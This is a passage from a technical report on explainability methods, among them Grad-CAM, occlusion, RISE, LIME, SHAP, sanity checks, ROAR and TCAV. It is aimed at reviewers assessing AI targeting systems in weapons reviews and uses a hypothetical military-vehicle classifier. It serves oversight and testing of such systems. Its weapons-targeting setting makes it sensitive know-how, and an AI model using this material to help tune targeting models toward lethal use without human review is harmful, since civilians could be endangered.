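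Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so the map omits anything that lowers the score, which could include a red cross on a roof. Because each *α*ₖ is an average over the whole image, the map can highlight places that did not affect the prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by leaving out the averaging.

### Hiding parts of the image

Another method is to hide part of an image and measure how the classifier's score changes. Suppose an adviser divides an image that raised an alarm into the vehicle and the background, then greys out one, the other or both. The classifier gives a score of 0.10 with both greyed out, 0.40 with only the vehicle visible, 0.50 with only the background visible and 0.90 with the whole image visible.

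Occlusion compares the full image with a version that lacks one part. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image to find out whether a network was recognising the object or using its surroundings. The attribution for a patch *p* is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* hidden).

In the example, hiding the vehicle lowers the score by 0.40 and hiding the background lowers it by 0.50. Occlusion can miss cues that duplicate each other. If either the tracks or the gun barrel is enough to trigger an alarm, hiding just one of them changes nothing, and both look unimportant. Sliding a 64-pixel square across a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 441 runs of the model.

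Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once. Their program makes a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switches each cell on or off at random. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, so that the "off" areas go dark. The model scores the result, and the program repeats this thousands of times. The value for pixel *i* is

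*R*ᵢ = (1/(*Np*)) Σₖ *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*ₖ) *m*ₖᵢ,

where *N* is the number of masks, *p* is the probability that a cell stays visible, *m*ₖᵢ is how visible mask *k* leaves pixel *i* (from 0 to 1), and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. This is roughly the average score when pixel *i* is visible.

With the four scores above, and each part visible half the time, the vehicle would get 0.65 and the background 0.70. A part that made no difference would still get the overall average of 0.475, so these numbers are not shares of the score, and only the differences within a map are informative. If the software rescales every map to run from blue to red, a trivial difference can look like a large one. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and still got some noisy maps.

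Many targeting models are object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. Masking a detector's input can shift a box, change its label or make it disappear, so there is no single score to follow. In D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) present in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, a program compares the original detection with every candidate that the detector produces for the masked image. The similarity is a product of up to three numbers:

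- the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover;
- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 if the probabilities are in the same proportions;
- the detector's confidence that the new box contains an object at all, if it reports one.

The highest similarity then replaces the score in the RISE calculation. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE itself can be adapted to detectors but mainly explains the label, while D-RISE also explains the location.

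D-RISE could be particularly useful in a review because it also works with boxes that the detector did not produce. An adviser could draw a box around a civilian whom the detector missed and compute which parts of the image matter for detecting that person. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that detectors often use things outside the box, such as ski poles when detecting skis or a tap when detecting a sink. A targeting model might use bare ground in the same way.

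### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple formula to the scores of altered images. Their method, LIME, divides the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), greys out random selections of them and records the scores. It then looks for a linear formula that imitates the model near this image:

*g*(*s*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

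where *s*ⱼ is 1 if patch *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the attributions. LIME chooses them to make

Σ *π*(*s*)(*f*(*s*) − *g*(*s*))² + *Ω*(*g*)

as small as possible. Here *f*(*s*) is the model's score for the altered image, *π*(*s*) gives more importance to images that resemble the original, and *Ω*(*g*) limits how many patches the formula may use.

If the four scores in the example are weighted equally and the formula can use any number of patches, the best fit is 0.075 + 0.35 × vehicle + 0.45 × background. It differs from each score by 0.025, which is quite close. A large error would mean that adding up separate contributions from each patch describes the model poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this error, and a reviewer should ask for it.

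LIME needs only the model's output scores. In 2016, it took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. LIME attributes a prediction to patches of the image, so it cannot reveal cues that are not located in any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". In overhead images, haze or the characteristics of a particular camera could be such a cue.

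The weighting *π* in LIME is a matter of judgement, and different choices give different attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that only one attribution of this additive kind meets three conditions. The credits and the score with nothing shown must add up to the actual score. A missing part must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall. The solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among players. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP. The credit for part *i* is

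*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of parts, *S* is any set of parts that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those parts are visible. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the parts in *S* come before *i* in a random order. The Shapley value of *i* is thus the average amount that revealing *i* adds to the score, taken over all orders.

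Two parts can be revealed in only two orders. Revealing the vehicle first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. Revealing it after the background raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. The vehicle's credit is the average of these gains, 0.35. The background adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.45. The two credits add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with both parts revealed (0.90) and the score with neither (0.10). The credits match the LIME weights here, but with more parts the two methods usually differ. A reviewer would conclude that the background contributed more to this alarm than the vehicle did.

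An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of parts, which is 2ⁿ scores. Ten parts require 1,024, and fifty require more than a quadrillion. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of combinations and fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME, giving each combination the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|)],

where C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of ways to choose |*S*| parts from *n*. Using every combination would give exactly the Shapley values. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP needs only scores.

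Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one throughout. The Shapley value gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the result at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Two heat maps of the same decision may therefore differ even though nobody has made a mistake.

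### What counts as absent

All the methods that hide parts of an image have to put something in their place. Suppose the adviser repeats the Shapley calculation but blurs the hidden parts instead of greying them out:

| | Hidden parts greyed out | Hidden parts blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing shown | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with the vehicle alone | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Score with the background alone | 0.50 | 0.30 |
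| Score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Credit for the vehicle** | **0.35** | **0.60** |
| **Credit for the background** | **0.45** | **0.20** |

The two versions use the same model, image and formula but lead to opposite conclusions. A reviewer who received only the grey version would suspect a spurious cue, while one who received only the blurred version would probably be reassured.

Such a reversal has at least two possible explanations, which differ on which version to trust. A grey patch has sharp edges, so the model may respond to a vehicle-shaped patch in a dirt yard as if it were a vehicle, which would make the score for the background alone too high. If so, the blurred version is more trustworthy. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem in their work on RISE, where an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to report a balloon. The other possibility is that the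 classifier responds to brown ground around a vehicle. Blurred dirt is still brown, so blurring would leave that cue in place, and part of the ground's effect would be attributed to the vehicle. The scores in the table are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

A single-colour baseline also hides cues of that colour. In Integrated Gradients, a black pixel compared with a black baseline has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however much the model relies on it. A vehicle's black shadow could decide the model's output and still be blank on the map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes the same point about a patch that already matches the fill colour.

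A realistic replacement seems better. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, proposes that a baseline should be a plausible image, close to the original, that scores near zero for the class in question. For the classifier, this might be the same yard with a farm truck in it. To measure the effect of the ground, the baseline would instead show the same military vehicle on a road. According to the textbook, the most promising approach is inpainting, in which software fills the gap with realistic content. But inpainting software also learns from images, and if most of the military vehicles in those images were on bare ground, it may paint the dirt back in.

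SHAP has a related difficulty, because it handles a hidden part of an image by averaging the classifier's score over what might have been there. One version draws the hidden part from images in general, while another draws it only from images that match the visible part. Suppose a classifier ignores the ground and scores every military vehicle 1 and every civilian vehicle 0. Half of all vehicles are military, but 90 percent of those on bare ground are. For a military vehicle on bare ground, the average score in the matching version rises from 0.5 with nothing shown to 0.9 with only the ground shown. That version gives the ground a credit of 0.2, while the general version gives it zero.

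Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the general version for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues object that it tests models on combinations of features that never occur. For a reviewer looking for spurious cues, the general version seems preferable, since it can't give credit to features the model ignores. But it may test the model on unrealistic images, such as tanks in car parks, and the model's behaviour on these may tell the reviewer little about ordinary use.

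No baseline seems to work everywhere. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes a comparison of several options, including black, noisy and blurred images, in which none was the best choice for the task. A reviewer should at least ask what replaced the hidden parts and request a second explanation made with a different replacement. If the two disagree as in the table, neither is good evidence about the ground's role, and the testers should photograph military vehicles on roads and civilian ones on dirt.

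### Aerial, radar and infrared images

Recent work on military and overhead imagery still relies heavily on these methods. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) introduces MS-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, for synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The paper reports that the new maps preserve more detail of the target. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examines explanations of networks that classify scenes in remote-sensing images. It cites work including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output for a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) recommends RISE for object detectors in general because it works without access to their internals.

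Published comparisons for infrared targeting seem to be scarcer. One cannot simply copy a baseline from ordinary photography to infrared or radar images, because a blacked-out area in them still carries information that the model may use. If an infrared display shows hot surfaces as white, black means cold, so blacking out a warm engine makes the vehicle look as if it has been parked for hours. In a radar image, black means that hardly any echo came back, as happens with calm water or the area behind a tall object.

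### Access and computing needs

If a reviewer cannot access a model's internals, advisers can still run occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP, or D-RISE if the model is an object detector. To do so, they must be able to feed in altered images and read the output. A weapon whose camera is wired directly to the model may offer no way to do this, so the state should ask for a test interface in the purchase contract.

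Some systems report only whether there is an alarm, not a score. The masking methods still work, but less precisely. In RISE, a pixel's value becomes the share of alarms among the masked images that leave it visible. With 8,000 masks, about 4,000 images show each pixel, and the standard error of that share is at most about 0.8 percentage points. This is precise enough to find a strong cue, but a weak one might be missed.

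A manufacturer that keeps the model's weights secret could produce the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM maps itself. But it would then also choose the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the layer for Grad-CAM, and the reviewer's advisers could not repeat the calculation with a different baseline or layer.

The table below gives the number of runs for one image and for all 3,000 images of civilian vehicles in the running example.

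| Method | Access needed | Runs per image | Runs for 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1, forward and back | 3,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300, forward and back | 60,000 to 900,000 |
| Grad-CAM | An internal layer and its gradients | 1, forward and partly back | 3,000 |
| Occlusion (64-pixel square, steps of 8) | Scores | 441 | 1.3 million |
| LIME (1,000 altered images) | Scores | 1,000 | 3 million |
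| Exact Shapley values, 10 parts | Scores | 1,024 | 3.1 million |
| RISE | Scores | 4,000 to 8,000 | 12 to 24 million |
| D-RISE | Boxes and class probabilities | 5,000 | 15 million |

These numbers are manageable for a review that lasts months. Petsiuk and colleagues ran D-RISE on one data-centre processor, and it took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another. At those speeds, 3,000 images would take between two and a half and six days, and the six false alarms would take 7 to 17 minutes. An operator with a few seconds could not wait for D-RISE on similar hardware, but a plain gradient or a Grad-CAM map would probably be ready in time. Both need access to the inside of the network, so a state that wants them on the operator's screen has to agree on that access with the manufacturer before it buys the system.

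## Testing whether a feature attribution is true to the model

Explanation software will draw a heat map for any network it can run, including one that has learned nothing. A reviewer should therefore not accept a heat map as evidence about a targeting model unless someone has tested the map against that model.

Looking at a saliency map is not enough to tell whether it is true to the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The husky map alone would probably convince most readers, because it highlights the dog. Both maps may be faithful in a narrow sense, since the same pixels could affect both scores, but neither shows what the network does with those pixels.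 Rudin, who prefers interpretable models, objects that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label.

If a targeting model has several labels, the reviewer can also ask for the maps for labels the model didn't choose. If the maps for "tank" and "harvester" are nearly identical, they can't explain why the system chose "tank". This check doesn't work on the invented vehicle classifier, which has a single output. Its score for "civilian" is one minus its score for "military", so the gradient map for one label is the map for the other with the signs reversed. If the software drops the signs, the two maps are identical whatever the classifier has learned.

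### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The tester computes a map for the trained network, replaces weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image. In the main version, the tester randomizes the layer nearest the output first, then works down through the layers until nothing the network learned is left. At each stage the tester compares the new map with the original, for instance by ranking the pixels in each by importance. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the map hardly changes as the layers are randomized, it cannot have been explaining what the network learned.

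In a companion test, the tester shuffles the training labels so that they no longer have anything to do with the images, then trains a second network until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to more than 95 percent accuracy on the shuffled data, but on new images these networks did no better than guessing. If a map looks the same for the original network and the one trained on shuffled labels, it does not explain any real connection between images and labels.

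Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. When the weights changed, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed too, as they should, but maps from Guided Backprop did not. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A method like this would trace the tracks and gun barrel of a tank even if the classifier responded only to the ground, which would falsely reassure the reviewer.

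Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which preserves some of the image. But the signs became scrambled almost immediately. The rank correlation fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, and stayed much higher when they ignored them. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a map distinguishes cues that raise the score from cues that lower it, since a map without signs can look sound even if it is not true to the model.

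Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a good method can fail the test because of the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a random network might highlight the digit too. They designed tasks with a clearer answer, such as pairing a photograph of an espresso with one of a baboon and training the network to name only the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for networks without that training. Overhead images with one vehicle in the middle have the same weakness as the digits, so testers should include images with several vehicles.

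Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with the randomisation test. Maps of random noise get close to the best possible result, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backprop did badly on the randomisation test but clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's score. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the tester draws the random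 weights.

Neither passing nor failing the randomisation test is conclusive. A failure is a good reason to demand other evidence for the method, but a pass means little, because noise would also pass. Some recent papers still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed under randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

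The weight test takes little compute because it requires no training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to object detectors, which many targeting systems use. But the tester must be able to change the network's weights.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Another way to test a map is to treat it as a prediction. In a deletion test, the tester removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest and so on, and records the classifier's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the tester starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. A common summary is the average score over the steps,

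(*f*(*x*₀) + *f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₖ)) / (*k* + 1),

where *x*₀ is the image at the start and *x*ₖ is the image after the last step. A good map has a low average for deletion and a high one for insertion.

The alarm from the previous section scored 0.90 as a whole and 0.10 with everything hidden. The vehicle alone scored 0.40 with the rest greyed out and 0.70 with it blurred, and the background alone scored 0.50 and 0.30. Suppose one map ranks the background first and another ranks the vehicle first. Their deletion averages are:

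| Hidden parts | Map that ranks the background first | Map that ranks the vehicle first |
|---|---|---|
| Greyed out | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Blurred | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The first map scores better when the deletion test uses grey patches, and the second when it uses blurring. The test result therefore depends on the choice of replacement, as do the explanations the test is meant to check. A map made with grey patches will tend to do well in a deletion test that also uses them, whether or not the patches confuse the model. Testers should use a different replacement from the one used to make the map, and preferably more than one.

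Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the replacement can matter. Their network identified 76.68 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained a new network on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53 percent. The damaged photographs evidently still held most of the information, and the original network failed because it had never been trained on images like them. A steep fall in accuracy in a deletion test may therefore have little to do with whether the map found the right pixels. A useful comparison is to delete the same number of pixels at random. The map fails the test if deleting the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy no more than random deletion does.

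*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of language models, points out that these tests can also be unfair because they can remove different amounts of information for different explanation methods. This penalises some methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The paper proposes correcting the scores for the expected loss of information.

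### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address this problem. The tester computes a map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked 10 percent of pixels in each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The tester repeats this with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of pixels. Because each new network is trained on altered images, the altered test images resemble its training data. If its accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels probably carried information that a network needs.

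They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75 percent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

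On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random rankings. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, did not help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these two variants did so well.

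One possible reason is that ROAR favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM's smooth maps did slightly better than its own, and that smoothing its own maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions another problem, which is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if a map picks out a tank precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a tank-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise.

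The more serious problem for a weapons review is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the state is buying. Suppose the invented classifier responds only to the ground, and a faithful map highlights the ground. The tester removes the ground from every image and retrains. The new network learns the shapes of the vehicles instead, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up until every redundant cue is gone, which is one reason they remove pixels at several levels. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the related point that ROAR is more a measure of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. The reviewer already knows that ground and vehicle type went together in the dataset, and needs to find out which of them this classifier uses.

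ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered dataset to allow for chance, so testing one explanation method at five levels requires 25 trained networks, plus another 25 for the random comparison. ROAR therefore suits a defence laboratory choosing methods for many reviews better than a reviewer judging one map.

### When methods disagree

A cheaper check is to explain the same decision with several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They cared most about whether the methods named the same top features, and most also looked at the order and at whether each feature raised or lowered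 the score. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

|top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| / *k*.

If two maps of an alarm each name five patches and share two, their agreement is 0.4.

On photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so their rankings of the pixels were practically unrelated. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between unrelated methods would be, because both hide patches of the image and fit the same kind of linear formula to the model's scores. If hiding patches distorts those scores, both explanations will probably be wrong in the same way.

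Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Without a procedure, a reviewer's advisers might do no better. But a disagreement can be useful when two attribution maps lead to different predictions. If one map highlights the dirt around a vehicle and another highlights the vehicle's tracks, testers can edit the image to put the same vehicle on a road and run the classifier again. A large fall in the score would support the map that highlights the dirt. Some disagreements will remain because the methods measure different things.

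### What attributions cannot prove

These tests matter even for methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which follow from mathematical conditions that seem sensible. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that such conditions do not guarantee that an attribution is true to the model, and can even contribute to misleading attributions.

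The theorem applies to explanation methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline (or from the average over a set of comparison images). It is linear if, whenever one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a "moderately rich" family, one flexible enough for a model's behaviour near an image to vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

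Under these assumptions, a person who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. To see why, suppose two classifiers treat vehicles identically and differ only in how much the ground adds to the score. The comparison images are divided equally among dirt, road and sand, and the image being explained shows a vehicle on dirt. The version of SHAP that draws replacements from images in general gives the ground an attribution equal to what dirt adds minus the average of what the three surfaces add.

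| | Added by dirt | Added by road | Added by sand | Average | SHAP credit for the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Classifier B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two explanations are identical, but moving the vehicle from dirt to road leaves classifier A's score unchanged and lowers classifier B's by 0.6. A reviewer might take a credit of 0.2 or more to mean that the classifier scores vehicles higher on dirt than on road. That rule would be right about B but wrong about A, and the opposite rule would be wrong about B. More generally, a rule for detecting some behaviour can be scored by adding the share of models with the behaviour that it correctly flags to the share of models without it that it correctly clears. Tossing a coin scores 1, and in the worst case no rule based only on such attributions can score higher. The theorem covers questions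 a reviewer would ask, including whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove only that these methods can fail in this way. If a reviewer knows that a model is simple, the attributions can be informative, as they were for the toy model with two inputs. The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, which excludes plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but this doesn't show that those methods work. The theorem also applies only to conclusions drawn from the attributions alone, and a reviewer can run the model as well.

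They recommend running the model, because once someone has defined the question exactly, repeated runs can answer it more reliably than a complex attribution method. For the example in the table, two runs would be enough, one with the vehicle on dirt and one with it on road. But the reviewer has to think of the question first. A heat map may still be useful for suggesting one, and the theorem doesn't rule out that use, because the runs that follow would expose a bad suggestion.

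*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. When ground and vehicle type are correlated in the training data, one network may rely more on ground and another, equally good network more on vehicle type. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two networks, but a stable one must stay the same, and a complete one cannot rank the two features as tied.

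A reviewer should not require explanations to be stable across retrained networks, because the review is about one particular network. An explanation applies only to the weights that the testers examined. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart traces, suggests that this matters in practice. Its networks were trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and although all of them performed well, the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. If a manufacturer retrains a targeting model, the new version needs new explanations and new tests, even if its error rate is the same.

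### Choosing a measure of faithfulness

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight measures of faithfulness and show that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An evaluator still has to choose which altered inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

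Two of the measures are easy to calculate for an explanation that names a set of features *R*:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *R*).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the features an explanation names lowers the score. Low sufficiency is good because it means that those features almost reproduce the score by themselves. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its score if it detects tracks, a gun barrel or both, and 0.3 if it detects bare ground. A tank with tracks and a gun barrel, standing on bare ground, scores 0.9. One explanation of this score names the tracks and another names the ground.

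| Explanation | Score without the feature | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the feature | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bare ground | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The ground scores higher on comprehensiveness, because the barrel makes up for missing tracks, but the tracks score higher on sufficiency. Both measures describe the classifier correctly, so the choice between them depends on the legal question. To assess distinction, the reviewer mainly wants to know whether bare ground can cause an alarm when there is no military vehicle, which is a question about sufficiency. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ground alone does not cause an alarm.

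Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting can justify some of these choices. They apply this argument to US lenders, who must give accurate principal reasons when they refuse credit. Article 36 is less help to a reviewer because it does not mention explanations. The reviewer therefore has to choose the measure, and should do so before the tests to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one gives the more convenient answer.

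Some measures of faithfulness are too easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey note that one version tests only whether the attributions add up to the change in score, a test that complete methods pass automatically.

An explanation may also be right about how much a feature matters but wrong about whether it raises or lowers the model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 internal features of a language model by changing the features directly. In one part of the experiment, attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects and about −0.05 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results might differ for pixels in an image classifier. Still, a reviewer who wants to know whether a red cross lowers the score for "military vehicle" should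 check the direction separately.

Even a faithful attribution can be misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many popular methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical connection to the right answer. Suppose an infrared model measures how warm an engine looks and subtracts the air temperature. Air temperature alone does not indicate whether a vehicle is military, but the model uses it, so a faithful attribution will include it. A reviewer might mistake this sensible correction for a spurious cue. To tell the two apart, testers could check whether the model's error rate changes with the weather.

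### From one decision to many

A map can pass every test and still explain only one decision. A faithful map might show that the classifier flagged a tank because of its tracks, but it would not rule out the same classifier flagging a farm truck because of the dirt around it. Most of the tests above also start from individual images, so a manufacturer can report an excellent average even if the maps are badly wrong for a small group of images.

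The reviewer can learn more by treating explanations as a sample. If testers choose 60 alarms at random, check each explanation by changing the ground in the image, and find no case in which the ground decided the outcome, then the ground probably decides fewer than about 5 percent of such alarms. (If it decided 5 percent, the chance of finding none in 60 would be about 4.6 percent.) Like the error rate in the review file, this figure applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it may not hold for the farming district. Testers should therefore also check alarms and non-alarms from the conditions that worry the reviewer most.

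A developer can produce explanations that make a model look better than it is, so the reviewer's side should run the tests. For deletion and insertion, the testers only need to feed the model altered images and read its scores. For the weight test, they need a copy of the network that they can modify. For shuffled labels and ROAR, they also need the training images, which a manufacturer may be even less willing to hand over than the weights.

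## Explanations in human concepts, and models built to be readable

A heat map highlights areas of an image, but a reviewer usually wants to know about things, such as tracks, bare ground or a red cross. Concept-based explanations describe the model's behavior in terms of such things. Engineers can test a trained network for a named concept, or build a network that must compute its score from named concepts.

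### Testing a finished network for a concept

The best-known test is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) presented in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose a reviewer's advisers want to know whether the hypothetical vehicle classifier uses bare ground as a cue.

The advisers first collect images of bare ground and a set of random images. These need not come from the training data, and for some concepts Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images. The advisers run both sets through the network up to one chosen layer and record the outputs of its units, called activations. They then fit a flat boundary between the activations of the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary, *v*, is the concept activation vector. Moving an image's activations along *v* makes them more like those of bare ground.

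Next, the advisers take an image *x* of a military vehicle and compute how fast the network's output *z* changes as the activations move along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*.

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h* is the part of the network from that layer to *z*, and ∇*h* is its gradient. In a layer with two units, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −0.5), then *S* = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Because *S* is positive, a little more "bare ground" would raise the military score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which *S* is positive.

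Suppose it is positive for 82 of 100 images of military vehicles, while directions fitted to random images average about 50. This suggests that the network represents something like bare ground and that, for most of these vehicles, more of it would raise the network's score, but only if random directions rarely land as far from 50 as 82 does. If the rest of the network were a simple weighted sum, the gradient would be the same for every image, and any direction would score either 0 or 100. Random directions would still average 50, but an extreme score would not be evidence that the network represents the concept. To screen out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 50 percent. A reviewer should also check how many random directions scored at least 82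 or at most 18.

The count also ignores the size of the effect. In the toy model from the first section, bare ground matters six times as much as tracks, but both raise *z* in every image. Both would therefore get a perfect TCAV score, and a reviewer could not tell the fault from the legitimate cue. The advisers should also report the sizes of the derivatives. They should repeat the test on civilian vehicles, since a result for 100 military vehicles doesn't show that bare ground causes false alarms.

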